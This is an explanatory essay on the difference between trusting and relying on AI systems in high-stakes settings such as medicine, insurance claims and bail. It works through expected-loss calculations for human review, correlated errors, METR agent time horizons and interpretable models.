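# Trust in AI and the gains from using it in high-stakes decisions

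## What is the difference between trusting an AI system and relying on it?

Hospitals, banks and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to support decisions that can cause serious harm if they go wrong. The systems make mistakes, and so do the people who would otherwise decide. An institution that doubts a system can leave it switched off, have staff check its output, or keep it away from the most important decisions. Restricting reliance in these ways limits the harm from the AI's errors, but it also loses the benefit of the AI in cases where it would have decided better or faster.

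People who argue about this trade-off mostly talk about trust, which causes a fair amount of confusion because the word can refer to what someone thinks of a system, what they do with its output, or how good the system is. Each meaning needs its own name. Trust is a person's or institution's belief that an AI system will perform as needed. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system's output influence or settle a decision. Reliability is how often the system is right on a stated class of cases and how badly it fails when it is wrong.

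### How trust, reliance and reliability come apart

A primary care clinic can, for example, use software to screen diabetic patients for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A camera photographs the back of the eye, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one such system, IDx-DR, to read these photographs with no physician reviewing them at the point of care (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026, *When the Algorithm Speaks First*).

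Suppose the clinic's doctors read about a diagnostic AI that failed badly somewhere else. Their trust in the clinic's software drops, but it is as accurate as before, and if the clinic's protocol still sends every photograph through it, the clinic relies on it just as much. Now suppose a doctor who used to double-check the referrals retires, and the clinic starts acting on them unchecked. The clinic relies on the software more, though nobody trusts it more. Finally, suppose the clinic registers a new group of patients of a kind who were rare in the photographs the developers used to build the system. The software may now be less reliable at this clinic, even though its code hasn't changed, and the staff may go on trusting and using it as before.

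A reliability figure therefore means little without a stated class of cases. Hanhart and Zohar cite a pooled score of 0.959 for current retinopathy systems at detecting disease that warrants referral. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A system with an average that high can still do poorly on a small subgroup, and the score doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. Other systems do much worse, including some that are widely relied on. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 and missed 67 percent of the septic patients.

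Psychologists who study automation have long distinguished trusting a system from relying on it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

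People's trust in an AI system doesn't always match their reliance on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a good deal of research in which people say they trust an AI system and then don't use it. There is less evidence so far for the opposite pattern, in which people rely on AI despite trusting it less. In one cross-cultural preprint the paper describes, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

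People can lose confidence in an AI system and still follow it, which is the more worrying mismatch between trust and reliance when the stakes are high. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed studies of AI advice under risk and concluded that lower reported trust does not consistently reduce reliance to the same degree. The evidence is thin. Of the six studies they included, only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed participants to AI errors, and reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, raising the risk changed stated trust more than behaviour. The other four did not directly measure how reliance changed. Trust ratings and rates of following advice also have no common unit, so "fell less" is a loose comparison. Still, a hospital that wants to know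 how much its staff rely on a system would do better to look at how they use its output than to give them a questionnaire.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The standard terms for getting reliance wrong come from a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley. In their terminology, use means that human operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Abuse is when managers and designers automate a function without considering how this affects the people who have to work alongside it.

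Lee and See give two examples from before the current wave of AI. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the condition is. In a hypothetical example, if one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and an alarm catches 99 percent of sick patients but also goes off for 5 percent of healthy ones, then 1,000 patients produce about 50 false alarms and one true one. A nurse who learns from experience that about 98 percent of these alarms are false will probably start ignoring them all, including the true ones.

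*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes how experiments usually measure reliance, by scoring each decision by its outcome. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. This is easy to measure, but I think most people would agree on reflection that it is a bit unfair.

 

Suppose an AI reads a certain kind of scan correctly 95% of the time and a radiologist does so 88% of the time. If she always follows the AI, she accepts five wrong answers in every hundred scans. The outcome method counts all five as over-reliance, even though she would have made twelve errors on her own. Zhang reports an alternative by Fok and Weld, who judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to outperform the person on that decision. By their standard, she relied on the AI appropriately, unless something visible in those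 five scans showed that they were of a type she reads better than the AI.

An institution needs to compare the AI with a baseline, which is the process, usually human, that would make the decision without it. Over-reliance is following the AI where the baseline would do better, and under-reliance is rejecting the AI where the AI would do better. Zhang still uses the outcome method because researchers often have no clear way to make this comparison in an experiment. Published rates of over-reliance therefore mostly measure something slightly different from what a hospital needs to know.

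Lee and See's goal is appropriate reliance, which they think people achieve when their trust has good calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between how far someone trusts a system and what the system can do. (The word also describes AI systems whose stated probabilities match their results.) Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a system that is right 70 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether someone trusts the right function at the right time, as when a doctor accepts the retinal software's results on sharp photographs but doubts them on blurred ones.

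General suspicion of automation is a poor substitute for judging how much to trust a particular system. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. This is only one result, and a surprising one, but Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

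### Degrees of reliance

So far reliance has looked like a switch. Lee and See treat it that way for convenience and admit that it is often more graded, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. For AI in an institution, five degrees cover most arrangements, from least reliance to most:

1. No use. The baseline process decides every case.
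2. Advice. The system offers an opinion and a person decides. Software that marks fluid in a retinal scan, which an eye doctor then reads, belongs here.
3. A reviewed draft. The system produces a finished piece of work, such as a clinical note, and it takes effect only after a person has checked it. Hanhart and Zohar warn that text-generating systems may omit or invent clinically important details, so a lot hangs on the check.
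4. Delegation with spot checks. The output takes effect straight away, and people examine a sample of cases.
5. Full delegation. The output takes effect and nobody examines individual cases. A clinic that acts on every IDx-DR referral decision without auditing any of them has reached this point.

How much a policy tells people to rely on an AI system may differ from how much they rely on it in practice. Hanhart and Zohar describe fieldwork by Lebovitz and colleagues in three radiology departments of a teaching hospital, all of which used algorithmic tools as advice. In one department, radiologists worked to reconcile the tool's reading with their own. In the other two, they either accepted or dismissed the output without scrutiny. The difference lay largely in what they could check the output against. A chest CT scan let them scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier images,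 while a single X-ray of a hand gave them almost nothing. A policy that prescribes using AI as advice can therefore produce something close to full delegation or to no use at all. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine against contrary evidence, give further reason to expect this.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision are better understood as the size of the loss if it is wrong than as the possibility of any harm. Fike and colleagues count a context as high-stakes if a wrong decision may cause material, financial or health-related harm, a definition broad enough to include a parking fine. The size of the loss depends first on severity. Missing a case of sepsis can kill the patient, which is far worse than the afternoon usually wasted by a misfiled appointment. Irreversibility matters too. A surgeon can't put back a healthy kidney removed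 by mistake, whereas a bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused.

The number of people affected deserves more attention with AI than with human decision makers. Hanhart and Zohar point out that one radiologist's misses come from fatigue and blind spots and are largely uncorrelated from patient to patient. A model's misses are systematic and fall on the groups underrepresented in its training data, in every institution that uses it. Obermeyer and colleagues documented this kind of failure in a risk algorithm that governed the care of millions of people. Choosing a model may thus be a high-stakes decision for a hospital system even when each case the model handles is fairly minor.

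### Does it make sense to trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, compares a thief with a patient. The thief has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again next week. The patient has seen the same doctor for 15 years and is confident that she will help with his pain. Both rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that the thief trusts the homeowner. On the accounts Hatherley draws on, trust also requires a belief about the other person's motives. Annette Baier and Karen Jones hold that trust depends on the other person's goodwill, and Russell Hardin that it requires the other person to take my interests into account because they are mine. On these accounts, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill or motives.

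Hatherley also argues that trusting a doctor places an obligation on her, and we can blame her if she fails. When an AI misdiagnoses a patient, we look to blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital instead. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that AI satisfies only what he calls the rational account of trust, in which trusting means predicting performance and motives don't matter. He considers this reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

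In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations and doesn't require goodwill. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should beat. AI systems also have functions, so there are things they should do. If that is right, a user who expects a diagnostic system to get the diagnosis right can mean that it ought to, as well as that it probably will. Kelp and Simion add that people say all the time that they trust their cars, and that anyone who denies that people can trust a car has to explain why all these people are confused.

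Carter and Nyrup, two critics of Kelp and Simion, pressed an awkward consequence of this reply. YouTube's recommender might spread conspiracy theories while perfectly fulfilling its function of keeping people watching. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that this makes it trustworthy at anything else. Their position is consistent, but it brings trustworthiness very close to reliability on a stated task, which is roughly what Hatherley said was left once motives were excluded.

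Ferrario and colleagues define trust in a way that does not require goodwill, and Hanhart and Zohar adopt their account. On this account, someone trusts a medical algorithm when they rely on it and monitor less closely whatever makes it reliable. Trust in this sense is a kind of reliance, with less review, rather than a belief.

Both camps agree that people can rely on AI, and the trade-off depends only on that reliance. An output can help or harm a patient only if it affects her care, so a doctor's beliefs about the software matter to the patient only if they change what the doctor does. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, go further and argue that policy should stop trying to build trust in medical AI and instead secure reliance through enforceable law and clear accountability. Kelp and Simion object that people may refuse to rely on diagnostic systems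 they don't trust, and that their health will suffer as a result. They are probably right about some patients. But there is evidence that people also follow systems they say they distrust, so trust is only one influence on reliance, alongside workload, protocol and the effort of checking.

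## When does relying on an AI system beat the alternative?

Whether relying on an AI system is better than the alternative depends on how much each costs to run and how much harm their mistakes do, so the answer changes with the stakes.

### The AI alone against the human alone

Let p be the share of cases that a process gets right, C the cost of running it on one case, and L the loss from one wrong decision. The institution pays C every time and suffers L in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so its expected loss per case is

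C + (1 − p) × L

The AI alone beats the human alone when its expected loss is lower:

C_AI + (1 − p_AI) × L < C_human + (1 − p_human) × L

Subtracting C_AI and (1 − p_human) × L from both sides leaves

(p_human − p_AI) × L < C_human − C_AI

The left side is the extra harm from the AI's lower accuracy, and the right side is the money it saves.

Suppose an insurer has to decide claims for anything from lost suitcases to operations. A claims handler gets 95 percent of them right and costs 60 dollars a claim, while an AI system gets 93 percent right and costs 1 dollar. The AI's capability gain, meaning its improvement in accuracy, speed, cost or volume over deciding without it, is a saving of 59 dollars a claim. But it makes two more mistakes per hundred claims. If a wrong decision costs L dollars, those extra mistakes cost an average of 0.02 × L dollars a claim, so the AI beats the handler when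 L is below 2,950. If a wrong decision about a suitcase costs 500 dollars, the insurer should let the AI decide. If a wrong decision about an operation costs 10,000 dollars, the expected cost per claim, including the cost of deciding it, is 701 dollars with the AI and 560 with the handler, so the handler should decide.

As the stakes rise, the 59 dollars matters less and the gap in accuracy matters more. This favors having people make the high-stakes decisions only if people are more accurate. If the two accuracies were swapped, so that the AI got 95 percent right and the handler 93, the AI would be the better choice at any stakes. Its advantage would grow with the stakes, reaching 259 dollars a claim when L is 10,000. An insurer that was too cautious to use this AI on claims for operations would lose the most on its most serious claims.

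Finding out which process is more accurate requires measurement on the work in question, since a model's general reputation is a poor guide. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. But a model that falls short of an employee may still be the better choice for a task where mistakes do little harm.

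### Adding a reviewer

The insurer's third option is to let the AI decide and have someone check its decision before it takes effect. Suppose this review costs 20 dollars a claim and has a detection rate of one half, meaning the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors. The reviewer sends the claims with those errors to a handler, who makes a new decision on each.

The insurer pays 21 dollars per claim for the AI and the reviewer. The AI gets 7 percent of claims wrong. The reviewer catches half of these errors and passes those claims to a handler, which adds an average of 2.10 dollars per claim and brings the total to 23.10 dollars. The reviewer misses the other 3.5 percent, and the handler gets 5 percent of the redone claims wrong, which adds errors on 0.175 percent of all claims. The final error rate is 3.675 percent, so the expected loss per claim is 23.10 + 0.03675 × L.

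| Expected loss per claim, in dollars | L = 500 | L = 2,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 85 | 160 | 560 |
| AI alone | 36 | 141 | 701 |
| AI with review that catches half the errors | 41 | 97 | 391 |
| AI with review that catches a tenth | 53 | 148 | 655 |

Review beats the AI alone when L is above about 665 dollars. Below that, the insurer spends more on checking than it saves by avoiding errors. Review beats the handler alone at any value of L, because it is cheaper and more accurate. The AI and the handler make fewer mistakes together than either does alone, even though the AI is less accurate than the handler.

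These results depend on the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, the expected loss at 10,000 dollars is about 655 dollars, and the insurer should go back to the handler. Review this weak is never the best option, because it beats the AI alone only above about 3,070 dollars, where the handler is already better than both. A manager who adds a perfunctory check to make a risky system safe may be paying for the least sensible of the three arrangements.

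A general condition for review to be worth adding to the AI is

(1 − p_AI) × d × (p_human × L − C_human) > C_review

where d is the detection rate. The first two terms give the share of cases in which the reviewer catches an error. The bracket is what each catch is worth, since the human who redoes the case will probably avoid the loss but has to be paid.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build a model with the same structure. The detection rate rises with the effort a worker puts into checking, but each extra unit of effort improves detection less and is more burdensome than the last. The worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, though the employer might prefer a different choice. For a given level of checking, the expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either none or all. A small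 difference in workers' ability to spot errors can therefore switch the best policy from one to the other. In the insurer's case, with L at 10,000, a reviewer is worth having only if they catch more than about 24 percent of errors. Near that threshold, the two options cost nearly the same, so an insurer that slightly misjudges its reviewers loses only about 10 dollars a claim.

The example assumes that reviewers never spoil correct outputs, but real ones sometimes will. If the reviewer also wrongly flagged a tenth of the AI's correct decisions, handlers would redo another 9.3 percent of claims and get some of them wrong. The expected loss at 10,000 dollars would rise from 391 to about 443 dollars. Review would still be the best option here, but a reviewer who wrongly flagged more decisions, or who overruled the AI instead of passing the claim to a handler, could easily do more harm.

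### When some errors are far worse than others

So far every error has cost the same, but wrongly refusing an urgent operation is much worse than paying for an unnecessary one.

An AI system can make fewer errors than a person and still have a higher expected loss. If the insurer assumes that a typical error costs 1,000 dollars, the expected loss per claim is 71 dollars for the AI and 110 for the handler. But suppose one in fourteen of the AI's errors is a disaster that costs 50,000 dollars, while the handler's errors are all ordinary. The AI still gets 93 percent of claims right, but its ordinary errors cost an average of 65 dollars a claim, its disasters cost 250, and its expected loss is 316. The handler's expected loss is still 110 dollars, so the handler is the better choice.

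The repair is to give each process its own average loss per error:

(1 − p_AI) × L_AI − (1 − p_human) × L_human < C_human − C_AI

L is $4,500 for this AI and $1,000 for the handler. The rate of disasters is hard to estimate, because a test on 200 claims would contain only one disaster on average and quite possibly none.

Detection rates have the same problem. If the reviewer catches half of the errors but none of the disasters, review lowers the expected loss only from 316 to about 305. An insurer would do better to measure the share of total harm that its reviewers prevent.

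### When errors happen together

The expected-loss rule treats each case separately. This works if mistakes are scattered at random, but one fault in an AI system can affect thousands of decisions at once.

An insurer that decides 10,000 claims with a 1 percent error rate should expect about 100 wrong decisions. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every decision wrong, and no errors otherwise, the expected number is still 100, but there will probably be none. At 10,000 dollars an error, the expected loss is 1 million dollars in both cases, but in the second there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100 million. An insurer with 20 million dollars in reserve could easily pay for the independent errors but would go bankrupt if the shared fault occurred.

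Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two of n decisions, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With independent errors, that comes to about 10. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 100. Few institutions would notice a correlation that small by looking at individual cases.

Testing can also miss a shared fault. If errors are independent and occur in 1 percent of claims, a pilot of 500 claims would include about five. But if a fault appears only after hospitals change their billing codes, a pilot that ended before the change would miss it.

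Human errors aren't fully independent either, since handlers trained on the same bad manual will make the same mistakes. A single correction can also fix a shared fault everywhere. Still, the risk of a shared fault is a reason to keep some claims with handlers, even where the AI has the lower expected loss. If the AI decides only half of the claims, its worst failure does half the damage. An institution that could not survive the full damage may sensibly accept a higher expected loss to limit it.

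Running the same system again is a weak defence against this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps), normally runs each agent six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

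If the insurer's AI made errors independently on each run, two runs would both be wrong on only 0.49 percent of claims, so comparing them would catch most errors. But if the AI repeats the same errors every time, the comparison catches none of them.

People and AI systems may also find the same cases hard. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who redoes a task succeeds at the usual rate regardless of what the AI did, and the insurance example uses the same assumption. If handlers instead get only 60 percent right on the claims the AI got wrong, the expected loss with review at 10,000 dollars rises from 391 to about 513. This is still lower than the 560 for the handler alone, but most of the advantage is gone.

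### Demanding more reliability shrinks the task

Agents are less accurate on longer tasks because there are more chances to fail. An institution that requires higher reliability therefore has to delegate shorter tasks.

METR measures this with time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time, and finds where the curve crosses a chosen success rate. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts two hours, though it usually finishes much sooner than they do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent.

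Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, however far it has got. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and it makes the 50 percent horizon a half-life. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of doing Monday's work correctly, it has a 25 percent chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, the horizon at success rate p is

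T_p = T_50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, this gives a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 percent reliability and 14 minutes at 99 percent. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the horizon roughly tenfold, so at 99.9 percent it is less than a minute and a half.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its parameter k is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when the hazard falls during the task. For AI agents, k was around 0.6. The formula then raises the ratio of logarithms to the power 1/k, so tasks must be even shorter for an agent to complete them with high reliability.

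| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's estimate of the 80 percent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which falls between the two columns. The comparison is rough because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. If the true 50 percent horizon was longer than 16 hours, the constant-hazard model's error was larger.

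The 99 percent row is much less certain. METR doesn't report a horizon at that level because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

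Even the measured horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The horizons' doubling rate hardly changed.

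In November 2026, METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

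### Would shorter tasks be safer?

If the risk of failure builds up with each minute of work, an institution can make delegation safer by splitting a long task into short ones and checking the work in between. Splitting the task without these checks doesn't help, because every piece still has to be right. But if an agent fails mainly because it can't handle certain kinds of task, shortening them may help very little.

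The evidence for a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at every step, is mixed. Across 10,664 agent runs, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the geometric decline in success this implies fit 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than the alternatives. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failing. An institution that tested such a model only on shorter tasks would miss those failures. The kind of task also mattered almost as much as the model.

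Zhao argues that METR's usual curve cannot show that hazard falls during a task. If every task had a constant hazard but some were riskier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be the less risky ones. The overall curve would then fall more slowly at long durations, as if agents grew more reliable while they worked. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such runs found no evidence of falling hazard, and in METR's older data it suggested that hazard rose for the five strongest models. The sign of rising hazard disappeared in the newer data when he used only tasks that people had been timed on, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

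A more practical reason to doubt the 14-minute figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. A manager who cuts a half-hour task to three minutes, hoping to reach 99 percent, may therefore gain almost nothing.

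METR's tasks are also simpler to define than most jobs. They are self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and the people whose completion times were used to measure task length were new to each project. METR expects the length of task AI can handle to differ enormously between kinds of work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. A hospital or insurer shouldn't use that chart to decide how long a task it can give an AI.

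An important decision also doesn't automatically require an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. On claims where an error costs 10,000 dollars, the insurer's AI would have to be right 94.4 percent of the time to match the handler, given what it saves. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would reach that rate on tasks of about 80 minutes. People fail on long tasks too. Ord points out that METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, although their success rate then fell more slowly than constant hazard would predict. If the baseline is right 60 percent of the time, an AI that is right 80 percent of the time is a large improvement, but a 99 percent requirement would exclude it.

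## What is given up when an institution relies on AI less?

A manager who demands 99 percent accuracy may shut out an AI system that would do better than the current staff, but the demand is understandable. Staff often can't tell how an AI system reached its answer, so they struggle to separate its good answers from its bad ones. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts a licensed clinician, who is accountable for her own diagnosis, with an AI system, where accountability is spread across the developer, the hospital and the user. He adds that when the mix of patients changes, a system can lose accuracy without anybody noticing. Restricting the system helps with all of these problems and doesn't require anyone to understand how it works.

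### What each restriction costs

The simplest restriction is to ban the AI from a class of decisions. This reduces its coverage, the share of cases it decides. If a ban moves N cases from the AI to people, it costs the institution

N × (C_human − C_AI + (p_AI − p_human) × L)

where C, p and L are again the cost per case, the accuracy and the loss per error. When the total is zero or negative, the AI does not beat the baseline and the ban costs nothing. A hospital that never switched on the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed most septic patients, probably gave up very little.

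For the insurer in the earlier example, banning the AI from suitcase claims wastes 49 dollars a claim. Banning it from deciding claims for operations without a reviewer saves 141 dollars a claim. But if the ban is so badly worded that it also stops the insurer from using the AI with a reviewer who catches half its errors, it costs 169 dollars a claim compared with that arrangement.

Adding human review slows decisions and reduces how many an institution can make. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and the reviewers can check 600, the queue grows by 400 a day, however quickly the AI works. After a five-day week, 2,000 people are waiting, some of them for operations.

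An institution can also narrow what an AI agent has permission to do. If an insurer lets an agent read claim files but not send payments, the agent can recommend a settlement but can't complete it. One missing permission can rule out a whole task, even if the agent needs it only for the last step. But the restriction also limits how much damage the agent can do, which matters more when one fault could affect thousands of claims.

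Finally, the institution can insist on a model simple enough for its staff to understand. Whether this costs anything is a matter of dispute.

### Does a simpler model have to be less accurate?

A black box is a model whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. With an interpretable model, a person can see the reasoning behind each prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that choosing an interpretable model often doesn't mean accepting more errors, contrary to a common assumption.

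Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. Once someone has prepared such data carefully, simple and complicated models tend to perform about equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. She and her collaborators built a model that fits in a sentence. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

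A more general reason to expect results like this is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the black box and using a second model to explain it. If the explanation agreed with the black box on every case, the institution could use the explanation instead. If it agrees on only 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the rest, and users don't know which cases those are. An opaque model can also hide serious mistakes. Rudin reports that during the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model that rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

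In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. They complain that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. If that is right, most users don't know how much accuracy they would lose by switching to one.

The case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones is weaker for images and text. Nobody has a short list of rules that finds tumours in the pixels of a mammogram. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and their accuracy is close to that of ordinary neural networks, but they still rely on a neural network to measure how similar the parts are. There is also no interpretable substitute for a large language model that drafts clinical notes.

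Others question how much interpretability is worth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs that trials showed to be effective, without knowing how they work. He thinks institutions should ask for the same kind of evidence about AI. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

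An institution with tabular data should still try an interpretable model first, since it may gain transparency without losing accuracy. But it should measure whether that transparency helps anyone catch errors.

### Judges who ignore an algorithm

Researchers have used bail decisions, which rest on tabular data, to estimate what people lose by deciding without an algorithm. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to jail or release the defendant before trial, based on what the defendant might do if released.

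Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand New York cases to predict who would miss a court date, which they use as their measure of crime. In simulated decisions based on the model's ranking of defendants, crime fell by up to about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail roughly 40 percent fewer people with no more crime. If these figures are right, a court that rejects such a model out of distrust allows avoidable crime and jails people needlessly.

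Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose two defendants look identical on paper, but one comes to court with a supportive family and the other arrives drunk. The judge releases the first, who behaves well, and jails the second. The data include an outcome only for the first, so a model trained on them may wrongly conclude that both were safe to release.

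Kleinberg and colleagues partly get around this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose the court assigns cases almost at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can have the model pick the ten riskiest of them to jail, then check whether the remaining 80 missed fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80. If so, the model chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers didn't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The test can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail. The headline figures include such people, so they depend on assumptions about how those people would behave.

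A judge may also want something other than what the model predicts. For example, a judge might deliberately release a single mother who could miss her court date, to keep her with her children. That decision would be a mistake by the measure of a model trained on court attendance. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some other goals a judge might have and found that their simulated policy could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. This weakens the objection, though it doesn't cover every reason a judge might have.

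Judges seem to make real prediction errors. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were meaningful.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that leniency alone didn't count against a judge. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other goals are less likely to explain the results. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

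Forbidding overrides would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions, but the court would lose the skill of the best ones. To keep that skill, it would have to track how each judge's overrides turn out.

In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk assessment tool's scores in a random selection of cases and decided the others without them. Kosuke Imai and co-authors analysed nearly 1,900 of these cases and found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved. A later analysis of the experiment concluded that following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

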